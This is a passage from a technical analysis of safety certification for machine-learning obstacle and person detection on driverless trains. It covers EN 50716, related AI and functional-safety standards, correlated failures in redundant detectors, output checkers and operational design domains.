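The training program also fits the standard's definition of a T3 tool, one whose output can contribute to the executable code or data. From SIL 1 upwards, the supplier needs evidence that a T3 tool's output conforms to its specification, or that something detects failures in that output. A compiler's output has such a specification, because the machine code must do what the source code does. The equivalent for training would be a full description of the correct parameters, but a supplier who could write one would not need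 to train the network.

### What "not recommended" means

EN 50716 includes artificial intelligence and machine learning in Table A.3, its list of software architecture techniques. The corresponding entry in the earlier EN 50128 covered only artificial intelligence used to correct faults, so a supplier could argue that an obstacle detector lay outside it. The new entry is broader, so that argument no longer works.

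The entry is not a ban, because a supplier may use a technique that is not recommended if it records its reasons in the Software Quality Assurance Plan or a document the plan refers to. The annex also explains which parts of a machine-learning application to develop conventionally when the application has to meet a SIL, which would be pointless if the standard excluded such applications.

The supplier still takes a considerable risk, because none of the approved combinations of techniques in Table A.3 includes machine learning. If a supplier uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only whether the supplier applied it correctly. If the supplier justifies a different set, the assessor can accept or reject it. A project could spend years collecting images and training a detector before learning that its assessor disagrees, so the supplier needs to involve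 the assessor before training starts.

At Basic Integrity the table has a dash, meaning no recommendation for or against. Both published targets for obstacle detection are SIL 1 or higher, so a learned component could qualify for Basic Integrity only if conventional parts performed the safety function. The supplier would then have to show that the learned component cannot interfere with those parts, for example by overwriting their data or using too much processor time.

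### The draft amendment of April 2026

CENELEC's working group on the standard has drafted an amendment to clear up misunderstandings about these provisions. According to its foreword, in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), the amendment introduces no new technical requirements. Most of the new material concerns tools. Developers increasingly use generative AI to draft code, test cases and documents, and some had apparently read Table A.3 as discouraging this.

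The draft limits the table to the architecture of run-time functions, which the software performs in service, so the table still applies to an obstacle detector. According to the text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, it does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code or application data. An engineer may therefore use a language model to propose test cases without having to justify a technique that is not recommended, although the ordinary rules for tools still apply. The draft also advises developers to record the versions of any models and data that a cloud-based tool relies on, because the provider may change them.

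Signalling companies often write one generic program and configure it for each site with application data, such as the track layout. A supplier should not be able to take training outside the table by presenting the network's calculation f as the generic program and its parameters θ as application data, which the table excludes. The detector as a whole is still a run-time function whose architecture includes a learned component. The parameters would also still need checking as application data. EN 50716 makes functional testing of application data mandatory at every level, and the approved combinations for SIL 3 and SIL 4 include a formal review or inspection. Reviewers cannot judge a list of several million numbers the way they can check a track layout.

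The working group says it went no further because it considers standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields too immature for EN 50716 to refer to them or relax its provisions. The draft does drop the 2023 annex's discouraging statement that only industries without rigorous software verification were integrating machine learning into their products.

CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond to the enquiry. Serbia's standards body closed its national vote on 5 June, according to its catalogue entry (ISS, *Railway Applications*, 2025). iTeh Standards still lists the amendment at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 25 April 2027. Until CENELEC publishes an amendment, the 2023 text applies unchanged.

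### The four unsolved challenges

The 2023 annex and the draft both list four challenges that CENELEC is not confident can be solved with existing techniques or those under development.

The first item in the list is complete and accurate training data. The data must include enough cases that the railway is sufficiently unlikely to produce a situation unlike any of them. Rare situations make this difficult even for large collections. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 unusual kinds of encounter, such as a person under a tarpaulin, and each makes up one encounter in 100,000. Together they account for 1% of encounters. A random collection of 10,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of missing any particular kind, because (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 0.90, so about 0.9% of future encounters will be of a kind absent from the data. If the detector missed all of these, they alone would use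 up nearly all of safe.trAIn's 1%. A network may well recognise some kinds of encounter that were absent from its training data, but the supplier has to show this.

CENELEC's second concern is verifying the trained software. The network's structure does not show what the tests have covered, and the annex also rules out static analysis as a supplement. This conflicts with the approved combinations of techniques for testing components. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, a supplier can combine code coverage with either static analysis or tests that run the component. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, it needs code coverage, tests that run the component, and either static analysis or formal proof. The annex goes too far if it means that no analysis of a network is possible, because researchers can prove some limited properties, although those proofs do not establish that a network detects people.

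A network that passes every test may still have learned the wrong function. This is a problem of validation, which means checking that software suits its intended use. If most of the people in the training images are track workers in orange jackets, the network might learn to detect orange jackets instead of people. It would then perform well on test images from the same collection but miss a child in a grey coat. Machine learning is used because it can generalise beyond its examples, but this also means that no specification lists the cases in which the network should respond.

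The last challenge combines adversarial attacks with missing causality. An attacker can sometimes change how a network classifies an object by altering the image in ways a person would hardly notice. A trespasser has little reason to try this, though a vandal might. The weakness matters even without an attacker, because a network relies on statistical correlations between images and labels and has no model of why a person looks as they do. A change that is irrelevant to a human observer can therefore still alter the output.

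### What other standards offer

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024 on AI and functional safety, provides a scheme for classifying such cases. It defines three technology classes. In Class I, developers can use existing functional-safety standards to develop and review the technology. In Class II those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk. In Class III nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. The report combines these classes with levels of usage, illustrated here with railway examples:

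| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | A detector whose output applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of such a system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic function that reports a dirty camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, able to make automated decisions | A tool that generates code for a safety function |
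| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A driving optimiser that makes ATP intervene more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A passenger information system |

The running example belongs at level A1, because the train brakes on the detector's output without a human decision. Its technology class cannot be Class I, because EN 50716 provides no adequate way to verify a trained network. Anyone who shares CENELEC's doubts about the four challenges would choose Class III, while a supplier who believes that statistical testing, monitoring and conventional safeguards can together reduce the risk far enough would choose Class II. That belief is easier to defend at low speed and for a PFD of 1% than for 10⁻⁷ per hour.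 The supplier therefore has to justify Class II with evidence for particular operating conditions, and cannot infer it from the type of network.

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so a supplier cannot claim conformity with it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, which is intended to provide requirements as well as guidance and examples of application. Both TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508 were still drafts in 2025, so a supplier planning to rely on either has to check its current status. safe.trAIn relied on the European version of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, but that edition's software tables mention artificial intelligence only as a means of correcting faults, and they mark that use as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards.

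Road-vehicle engineers have had to face the perception problem more directly. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun blinding a camera that is working as designed. Developers must identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the known scenarios, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. This fits a failure to detect a person much better than a fault-based standard does. But developers have to set the criterion themselves, and the standard cannot specify when they have searched long enough.

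ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for the AI elements of a road vehicle. Developers must derive safety requirements for the element, manage its data sets from specification to maintenance, verify and validate the trained result, and build an assurance argument and keep it up to date in service. These requirements cover the steps between the system requirement and the trained parameters, which EN 50716 does not address. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify what recall is required or how many images are sufficient, and it builds on automotive integrity levels that have no official conversion to SILs.

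ANSI/UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, in which the developer must make explicit claims, support them with evidence, and respond to long lists of hazards and pitfalls. An independent party must assess the result. The developer may choose any technology and test method. This makes the standard easy to transfer to trains, but the assessor still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The standard's examples and checklists are mainly about road vehicles, and Peleska and colleagues note that the checklists may need revising for other kinds of system.

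### The case for certifying slower trains

Jan Peleska, Anne Haxthausen and Thierry Lecomte proposed in 2022 to use UL 4600 for the part that the railway standards do not cover. Peleska and colleagues restate this argument in a later report and add ISO 21448. They present the argument as a thought experiment about GoA 4 trains on open lines, where people can reach the track and stations may have no platform doors.

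The proposal depends on limiting the train's autonomy. A conventional interlocking still allocates routes, and trains do not negotiate with each other. On board, information passes through sensing, perception, planning, prediction, control and actuation, and only perception uses machine learning. Everything downstream follows fixed rules, such as slowing down when the detector reports an obstacle, and no component learns in service. Most of the system can then be certified under the existing railway standards, and only perception needs a safety case under UL 4600. To make that case easier, the design uses redundant detection channels that fail independently. In one variant, three subsystems, each with two channels, must agree, and the train falls back to a safe state if they do not.

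On this basis the researchers consider freight and metro trains certifiable. They rule out high-speed passenger trains, however the rest of the control system is built, because their evidence for camera-based detection covers speeds only up to 120 km/h. New measurements at higher speeds could raise that limit. Even below it, the detector needs enough range for the train to stop, which at 120 km/h takes about 800 metres on the braking figures used earlier.

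The argument for using another standard assumed that the railway standards do not apply to learned perception. EN 50716 has since weakened that premise, because it applies to all software in signalling and on board trains, and its entry for machine learning covers the detector. A safety case under UL 4600 cannot replace an assessment under EN 50716. It could still supply the recorded reasons that EN 50716 requires for using a technique that is not recommended, and an assessor could find them convincing.

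The deeper disagreement is about evidence. The Bremen team believes that statistical tests informed by the network's internal structure can establish a residual error probability, which would address CENELEC's challenge of verifying the trained software. In 2026 the working group could have referred to outside standards for such cases, but it judged them too immature. That caution is reasonable for a document that covers every signalling and on-board function at every speed, but it does not refute an argument limited to one freight train on one type of line. However, no assessor has yet reviewed the Bremen argument, and its weakest point is probably the independence of the channels, because cameras in the same fog, or networks trained on the same images, are likely to miss the same person.

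## Dividing the function between learned and conventional parts

A supplier can get part of a function's safety from outside the learned component. Conventional equipment can limit what the train does with the component's output, additional detectors can watch the same stretch of track, or a conventional program can check each output before the train acts on it. All three arrangements reduce what the supplier must show about the component, but by very different amounts. When the task is finding people on the track, limiting the train's response does little about a missed person, and additional detectors help only to the extent that they detect people the component misses. The checking program cannot catch a missed person because it has no detection to check.

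### Keeping learning inside perception

The train controller of Peleska and colleagues uses learning only for perception, and a conventional program called the kernel decides how to respond to a reported obstacle. If the obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train with the service brakes, since an animal or a person may well move, and stops the train if the obstacle stays. If the obstacle is too close for the service brakes, the kernel applies the emergency brakes. Other rules cover equipment failures. When the train loses its precise position, it slows down until it passes a balise, and when a vital perception module fails, someone has to drive the train remotely or board it.

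This leaves only perception in need of new kinds of evidence, but confinement does not help when it is unclear how to specify adequate performance. For that reason, the Bremen researchers excluded from their analysis a module in the design meant to replace the driver's sense that something is wrong with the train, from an odd noise or a hot bearing.

The amount of conventional protection against a perception error depends on the task. If a learned component misjudges the train's position from landmarks, the next balise corrects it. If it misses a signal, a map of signal positions can reveal the omission. The obstacle detector has no comparable backup, because ATP cannot detect people. The kernel will brake correctly for every person the detector reports, but if the detector misses someone, the kernel will let the train continue towards them at line speed.

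The German research project KI-LOK ran into the same limit in a formal proof. Thales supplied the case study, a locomotive moving through a shunting yard. The researchers described the steering system in B, a mathematical language for stating what must always hold in a system, and used a model checker to search for sequences of events that break those conditions. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) reports that the steering system could be proved safe only by assuming that perception is correct. Under that assumption, the proof rules out steering mistakes. The model also helps to identify which perception errors are dangerous, such as seeing a "track free" sign where there is none, but it does not establish how likely those errors are.

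### The Bremen design: six channels that must all report a clear track

The Bremen researchers use redundancy to make missed obstacles rarer. Their basic unit is a module with two channels that do not communicate, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, although the researchers would also accept two differently trained networks. A voter combines the results. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, it reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and if the channels estimate different distances, it passes on the shorter one. If the channels disagree for some time, it also reports a fault.

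The complete detector has three such modules and another voter. The train continues only while all three modules report a clear track, and any disagreement triggers an emergency stop. The researchers call this arrangement "three out of three", which can mislead because all three modules must agree that the track is clear, not that there is an obstacle. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, name voting rules by how many detectors must find the object. "Affirmative" voting requires only one, while "unanimous" voting requires all of them. In their terms, the Bremen design is affirmative. Requiring a unanimous vote to detect a person would be dangerous, because a single channel could then suppress a correct detection by the other five.

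The calculation needs two input values. Each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 4%, and an obstacle or degraded images, for instance in dense fog, occur twice in 24 hours. If the channels fail independently, both channels of a module miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04², or 0.16%. The researchers' Markov model, which also includes faults in the voter and the wiring, gives practically the same figure. The hazard rate of one module is therefore

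(2/24) · 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

which is more than a thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁷. With three independent modules the rate becomes

(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

and the design meets the limit with a factor of almost 300 to spare. Two modules would just miss it, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

The input values are estimates that railway experts considered plausible, not results from testing this detector on a train. The researchers noted that published error rates for both kinds of image processing were 2% or higher. The evidence covers speeds up to 120 km/h. Assuming two events a day is cautious, since safe.trAIn found that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. At one encounter per 5,000 operating hours, the illustrative figure used earlier, the rate for a single module would already fall to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

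The 4% is harder to judge because the formula uses it for the whole event, although it applies to only one processing cycle and the example detector completes ten cycles a second. As with recall per image, the true miss rate per encounter could be lower or much higher.

The design also causes false stops. If each channel wrongly reports an obstacle once in a million cycles, six channels running at ten cycles a second produce about one false alarm every five hours. Each false alarm stops the train unless another filter removes it. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels the train could continue when two of the three modules report a clear track. That would reduce false stops, but two modules that miss a person could then outvote the one that detects them.

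EN 50129 also poses a formal obstacle. The Bremen researchers point out that the standard accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and a network's tendency to overlook certain people is not a random hardware fault. The restriction makes technical sense because copies of a design share its mistakes. The Bremen channels are not copies, so whether their redundancy protects against such failures depends on how much their mistakes differ.

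### Why separately built channels fail together

Two channels that each fail in 1% of encounters fail together in 0.01% if their failures are independent. If both fail in the same encounters, they fail together in 1%, and the second channel adds no protection. In a 1985 paper, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee used a mathematical model of programs written by separate teams to explain why the result usually lies between these extremes.

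Their model starts from the difficulty of each case. Let θ(x) be the probability that a channel, built in a certain way, fails in encounter x. Averaged over all encounters, θ gives the ordinary failure probability of one channel. Two separately built channels both fail in encounter x with probability θ(x)², so over all encounters

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every encounter is equally difficult, and otherwise it adds joint failures. The two teams need not share staff, code or ideas for this to happen. It is enough that some people on the track are harder to see than others.

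To apply this to the Bremen figures, suppose that 10% of encounters are hard, such as a person in dark clothes at dusk, and the rest are easy. Each channel misses 40% of the hard encounters and none of the easy ones. Its average miss rate is still 4%, and within each group the channels fail independently. These numbers are invented, but they change the result enormously:

| Channels | Hazard rate per hour, all encounters equally difficult | Hazard rate per hour, 10% of encounters hard |
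|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 (one module) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 (two modules) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 (three modules) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

With six channels, the rate is 100,000 times higher than under independence and more than 300 times the Bremen target. Nagao and Machida prove that, under any voting rule, reliability cannot exceed the share of cases in which at least one detector is right. The Bremen voter already reaches this limit because it accepts a detection from any single channel, so a different voting rule cannot lower the rate.

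Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to channels built by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and both channels fail together less often than independence predicts. This is the best argument for pairing a network with conventional image processing, or a camera with a different sensor. Only measurements can show whether the covariance is small.

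Peleska and colleagues foresaw the problem and offer two defences. One is for fog, snow and sandstorms, when they expect at least one camera to detect that its images have become uniform or noisy and trigger a stop. This should work in dense fog. Thin fog is more dangerous because it hides a person at 300 metres but leaves nearby objects sharp, so the images do not look faulty.

The other defence is a statistical test. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its result. One channel may have recognised a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If a chi-squared test finds no dependence between the two sets of pixels, the researchers conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently. If it finds dependence, they retrain the network or change its structure.

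The test cannot support this conclusion. A channel that relies on a person's head and one that relies on the legs use different pixels, but poor light reduces the contrast of both. A test may also find no dependence because it is too small to detect it. At two events a day, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to fail together in about one event in 830,000. No railway image collection of a practical size could rule out joint failures that rare. A supplier can use the same test images to count joint misses directly, which would at least measure the right quantity.

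### What measurements of joint failure show

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) comes closest to a direct test of redundant networks. It reports correlation coefficients between the failures of image classifiers, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the networks always fail together. The researchers sorted the test examples by how uncertain the networks were and found that failures coincided most where the networks were confident. This is the worst place for failures to coincide, because a confident error gives no warning. They then trained networks specifically to fail on different examples and reached a coefficient of 0.07, which was still too high to treat the failures as independent.

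A coefficient of 0.07 sounds negligible, but for rare failures it is not. If two channels each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With p at 1% and ρ at 0.07, the channels fail together in 0.08% of cases, eight times the rate expected if they failed independently. The second term dominates more as single-channel failures become rarer.

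Detectors that use different sensors should fail more independently than two networks that both use camera images. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over the same road scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, 2.9% of objects would have been missed by both detectors, but the actual figure was 5.2%. For pedestrians at all distances, the predicted figure was 29.4% and the actual figure was 37.1%. The correlations between the two detectors' misses were therefore about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres and 0.31 for pedestrians.

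The miss rates are a poor guide to a railway detector's performance, because the researchers counted every labelled object, including partly hidden ones, and treated a badly placed detection as a miss. Part of the correlation for pedestrians comes from mixing near and distant people, since both sensors perform worse at a distance. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect, which would also occur on a railway.

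The same formula gives the miss rate each sensor may have if camera and lidar together are to meet safe.trAIn's target of one miss in a hundred encounters. Each could miss 10% of people if the two failed independently, but only about 5% with a correlation of 0.16 and about 3% with 0.31. A second channel is still useful, because it lets each detector miss three to five times as many people as a detector working alone could. The Bremen target needs six channels that all fail together about 33,000 times less often than a single channel fails, and none of these measurements comes close to supporting that.

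Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar, whose algorithms can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. This matters for trains because a fallen tree or an unconscious person on the track is stationary. According to the framework, using different sensor principles can reduce such common factors but not eliminate them.

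Some common causes of failure arise between the sensors and the point where their data are combined. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when low sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. The assumption breaks down when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when a sensor has moved slightly from its calibrated position. In the second case, every sensor appears to work, but their measurements no longer line up. On a train, a small error in a sensor's angle could make a distant person appear to be on the neighbouring track.

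Using separate suppliers does not guarantee that detectors will differ, either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software written by AI, cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining several models brought less than half the improvement expected if the models were independent. It gives overlapping training data as one reason, which is a serious concern for railways because public railway images are scarce. Two companies that train on the same few collections may deliver detectors that both lack training examples of the same kinds of people.

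### safe.trAIn's mixture of sensors and detectors

The safe.trAIn architecture is designed to use different components at every stage. Meller and colleagues describe cameras and lidar feeding several data paths, some with learned detectors and some with conventional ones. The project called this "non-conventional redundancy" because the paths are deliberately dissimilar, whereas ordinary redundancy often duplicates the same equipment. The designers recorded each path's abilities in a matrix, including how well a person can explain its results. One of the person detectors, for example, was a small three-layer network, chosen partly because its decisions are easier to trace than those of a deep network.

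The system combines the paths in three stages. Low-level fusion merges similar measurements, such as the points from two lidars. Mid-level fusion combines lidar points with the boxes that a camera detector draws around objects. High-level fusion collects the detections from all paths and tracks each object over time. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate with each new measurement, refines the object's position and size. The Dempster-Shafer method combines the degrees of belief calculated in each path that the object exists and that it belongs to a given class, such as person.

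High-level fusion then uses both AND logic, in which several sensors must detect an object, and OR logic, in which one is enough. Suppose that each of two independent sensors misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear sections. OR logic lowers misses to 0.01% but raises false alarms to about 2%. AND logic lowers false alarms to 0.01% but raises misses to about 2%, twice the rate with one sensor. Meller and colleagues present the combination as a balance between safety and availability. For a safety case, the supplier has to state when AND applies, because the second sensor makes the train less safe in those situations.

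Following objects over time has a similar drawback. Confidence in an object grows with repeated measurements, which suppresses brief false alarms but delays the response to someone who has just stepped onto the track.

The design also contains parts that all paths depend on. Learned track detection in the camera image determines the danger area ahead of the train. If it marks the wrong track, the system may place a person outside the danger area even when every sensor has detected them correctly. The architecture provides a digital map for building the scene and for monitoring, which could reveal some of these errors. The project also added two monitors to the high-level fusion. One checks conditions that the fused result must satisfy, and the other checks the final object list for contradictions and for objects that appear or vanish implausibly.

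safe.trAIn's approach is more promising than six camera channels, because lidar brings its own light and does not need a contrast in colour. But the evidence for the mixture is thinner than the design suggests. The components that Meller and colleagues list for the prototype are a learned track detector, several learned person detectors, a learned detector for large obstacles, and the fusion methods. The list includes no conventional detector, although the architecture provides for such paths. The learned detectors also drew on a common pool of training data, the public OSDaR23 collection and Siemens Mobility's own recordings. An assessor would need joint miss counts for the paths of the finished system, broken down by distance and light, before giving credit for their dissimilarity.

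### Checking each learned output

A checker receives the network's result and the evidence for it, and accepts or rejects the result by fixed rules without searching the scene itself. Daniel Jackson and colleagues proposed this arrangement for road vehicles in 2021 under the name "certified control". The network must supply a certificate containing everything the checker needs. Because the checker is small and conventional, engineers can verify it by established methods, while the network remains unverified.

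KI-LOK built such a checker for three shunting signs. Sh0 means stop, and Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. All three show two half-discs and differ only in the angle. Roßbach and Leuschel's certificate contains the image, the type of sign and the box around it. The checker looks inside the box for two separate shapes of similar area and orientation. It then compares their angle with the expected value, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7, with a tolerance of 18 degrees.

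They tested it with three sizes of the YOLOv8 detector on 28,283 generated images, which contained 43,638 signs:

| Detector | False detections without checker | With checker | Recall without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The checker removed practically all false detections and took only 0.7 milliseconds per sign, but it also rejected between 10% and 15% of the correct detections. The researchers made the images by distorting a few pictures of signs and pasting them onto views from a driver's cab, so the results show that the principle works but not how the checker would perform on a real line. They had also not yet proved that the program follows its rules, although the main advantage of such a small checker is supposed to be that this can be proved.

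The checker protects the train when it rejects a false "proceed" but endangers it when it rejects a correct "stop". The project observed this effect in the simulation described earlier, which connected the detector, the checker and the B model, with 500 runs for each setting. The simulation's map-based stopping rule is a safety shield, a conventional part that blocks actions known to be unsafe. With the shield alone, 82.8% of runs were safe, and adding the checker for all signs reduced this to 63.0%.

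*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* traces the cause to signals that changed. The detector first correctly recognised a permission to proceed, so the shield let the train approach. The signal then returned to stop, and the detector recognised this too, but the checker wrongly rejected the detection. When the researchers exempted stop signals from checking, 80.4% of runs were safe, and chance could explain the difference between this result and that of the shield alone. A checker should therefore let every restrictive output through and examine only those that allow the train to move.

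This rule causes a problem for detecting people. "Person ahead" is a restrictive output, so the checker should leave it alone. The checker would also have trouble judging this output, since signs have a prescribed shape, while people may stand, crouch, lie down or carry an umbrella. The output that needs checking is "no person ahead", but a detector that only draws boxes around people gives this output by drawing no boxes, which leaves nothing to put in the certificate. Roßbach and Leuschel accept this limit even for signs, and leave unrecognised signs to other measures, such as systematic test cases.

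### Making the network prove that the track is clear

One option is to reverse the task, so that the network must provide evidence that the track is free. The French company CLEARSY proposed this in a study for the International Union of Railways. In its *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), a network uses camera images to propose that a track is free, and an independent controller checks the proposal against rules for the shape of the path, the gauge, and whether the rails are parallel and curve plausibly. Safety then depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works internally. CLEARSY built a proof of concept with U-Net, a network that labels individual pixels, but its account gives no error rates.

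The reversal is an advance because the train now stops when there is no valid proposal, such as when the network fails to recognise the track in fog. But safety can rest on the controller alone only if every dangerous proposal breaks one of its rules, and rules about geometry do not ensure this. A fallen tree across both rails interrupts their outline, which such rules could detect. But a person crouching between the rails may hide neither of them, and the controller would then accept the proposal because it shows two parallel rails at the correct gauge.

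To close this gap, the certificate would have to contain evidence about the surface of the track as well as its shape. A lidar, for example, could supply measured points from the ballast and sleepers in every section ahead, and the controller could reject any section where points were missing or stood too high. The controller would then perform the safety function by conventional means, and the network would only help to find the track. The network's missed detections would no longer matter, but the lidar's range would limit the train's speed, because the measured points become sparse with distance. If the lidar can confirm a clear surface only up to 200 metres ahead, the train can travel at no more than about 60 km/h under the braking figures used earlier, even if the network can recognise a person much further away.

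## Specifying the operating conditions

A limit such as 60 km/h for a lidar with a range of 200 metres protects people only if railway engineers write it down, make someone responsible for keeping to it, and check that the list of limits has no dangerous gaps. They do this in the operational design domain (ODD), and a German document from May 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, describes how. But its scope excludes requirements for detecting people in a hazardous area, so the supplier in the running example has to derive the limits from braking distances, sensor physics and test data.

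### How to write down a condition

The concept of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the American standard that defines levels of driving automation, describes an ODD as the operating conditions for which developers designed an automated driving system, including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never defines an operating condition, and distinguishes three terms that engineers often confuse. The operational domain covers everything in vehicles' surroundings, such as terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic. The ODD is the part of that domain in which one system can operate safely by design. The ODD specification is the finite list of statements that defines the ODD. Replacing one camera with another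 changes the ODD but not the operational domain.

Fraunhofer IKS made a similar division in safe.trAIn. Its taxonomy classifies the conditions that any driverless train may encounter, and its ODD description sets the permitted values for one use.

Shakeri writes each statement in an operational design domain (ODD) as an attribute, a relation and a value, for example "speed < 60 km/h". His example is a car that may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. He translates the rule about pedestrians into "presence of pedestrian = false", which changes its meaning, because a prohibition does not keep everyone away. The difference is crucial on railways, where people walk on the tracks even though the law forbids it on most lines. An ODD that states "no people on the track" would exclude every situation in which the train needs its person detector.

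The values must also be measurable and verifiable, as ASAM, an automotive standards body, requires for its machine-readable ODD format. "Visibility of at least 1,000 metres" meets this requirement, provided that someone on the line or on the train measures it, but "good visibility" does not.

Limiting each attribute separately is not enough, because it permits every combination of the allowed values. A detector may work at 120 km/h on a clear day and at 40 km/h on a foggy night, but not at 120 km/h on a foggy night. An ODD that lists "up to 120 km/h", "day or night" and "visibility of at least 200 metres" permits all three. The specification therefore needs statements that link attributes, such as a maximum speed for each range of visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the range of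 a single parameter can be obvious, but its connections with others are almost impossible to specify in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather.

### What DIN DKE SPEC 99004 provides

DIN DKE SPEC 99004, *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), is a free 57-page document developed from the safe.trAIn taxonomy. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026), the specification ties an operational design domain (ODD) to a given AI system or one of its features rather than to a whole train, so one train can have several ODDs. The specification includes three examples: obstacle detection, visual inspection of trains for maintenance, and remote driving. The remote-driving example concentrates on acoustic conditions, which hardly matter for detecting people with a camera.

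The taxonomy's three main branches are scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. For the person detector, scenery includes curves, tunnels and platforms, environmental conditions include fog and low sun, and dynamic elements include people, animals and other trains. The road standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which is mainly for cars at automation levels 3 and 4, uses the same three branches. Meller and colleagues started from road documents but had to extend and adapt them in many places.

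Rail and road ODDs differ partly because a train cannot swerve. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) identifies the clearance gauge, the space close to the track, as decisive on a railway, whereas a road scene depends on all the routes that traffic could take. The gauge is easier to describe than those routes, so parts of a rail ODD can be simpler than a road ODD. Other parts need more detail because a train's long stopping distance makes far more of the surroundings relevant.

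The SPEC also sets out a life cycle in phases numbered from 0 to 10. Developers begin with the operational concept, the system definition and the risk analysis, under almost the same headings as in EN 50126. They then specify the system requirements, choose the ODD's attributes, reduce the ODD where necessary, and set requirements for software and hardware. During design they plan how to balance the data and how to test, deploy, operate and monitor the system. Validation, deployment and monitored operation follow. For the person detector, the railway therefore settles the line and the speed before anyone collects images. Otherwise, the project might discover later that its images show people at 100 metres when the system needs to detect them at 800.

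Lefebvre Renard and colleagues single out limit detection from the ten purposes that the SPEC gives for an ODD. Once the limits are written down, developers can work out which sensors or data they need to detect when the system is outside them. DIN's business plan for the project (2024) also lists deriving requirements, supporting safety and security analyses, choosing test scenarios, and arguing that the training and test data cover the operating conditions.

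The document has modest authority because DIN planned no public draft for comment and used a procedure that does not require all interested parties to take part. VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) nevertheless presents it as a new standard. The consortium did include Deutsche Bahn, Siemens, TÜV Rheinland and research institutes from several countries.

DIN states in the scope that the document sets no requirements for an ODD needed for safety functions, such as detecting people in a hazardous area. The document also contains no ODD for an actual route and no method for assessing one. A supplier can use the obstacle-detection example to organise the attributes, but has to find and justify the permitted values itself.

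### From "observe the line" to measurable requirements

Deutsche Bahn's rule 408.2341 requires the driver at the head of a train to observe the line, signals, level crossings and overhead line, and to look out for irregularities that could endanger the train. Drivers can follow this rule because they understand what an irregularity is. Read literally, the rule does not cover the running example, since a person on the track rarely endangers the train. Meller and colleagues still derive both safe.trAIn functions from it, finding people and finding large obstacles.

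To make the rule testable, they asked at what distance the system must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity. A requirement in this form might read: "In daylight of at least 1,000 lux, the system shall detect an object 1 metre high and 0.4 metres wide that reflects 10% of the light falling on it, at a distance of at least 110 metres." The numbers are invented, but the height is meant to include a small child, and the reflectivity to include dark clothing, which returns little light to a camera or lidar. In the German field experiments, drivers saw a person in a safety jacket from much further away by day, so a requirement that did not specify reflectivity would be easy to meet with a test dummy in a safety jacket.

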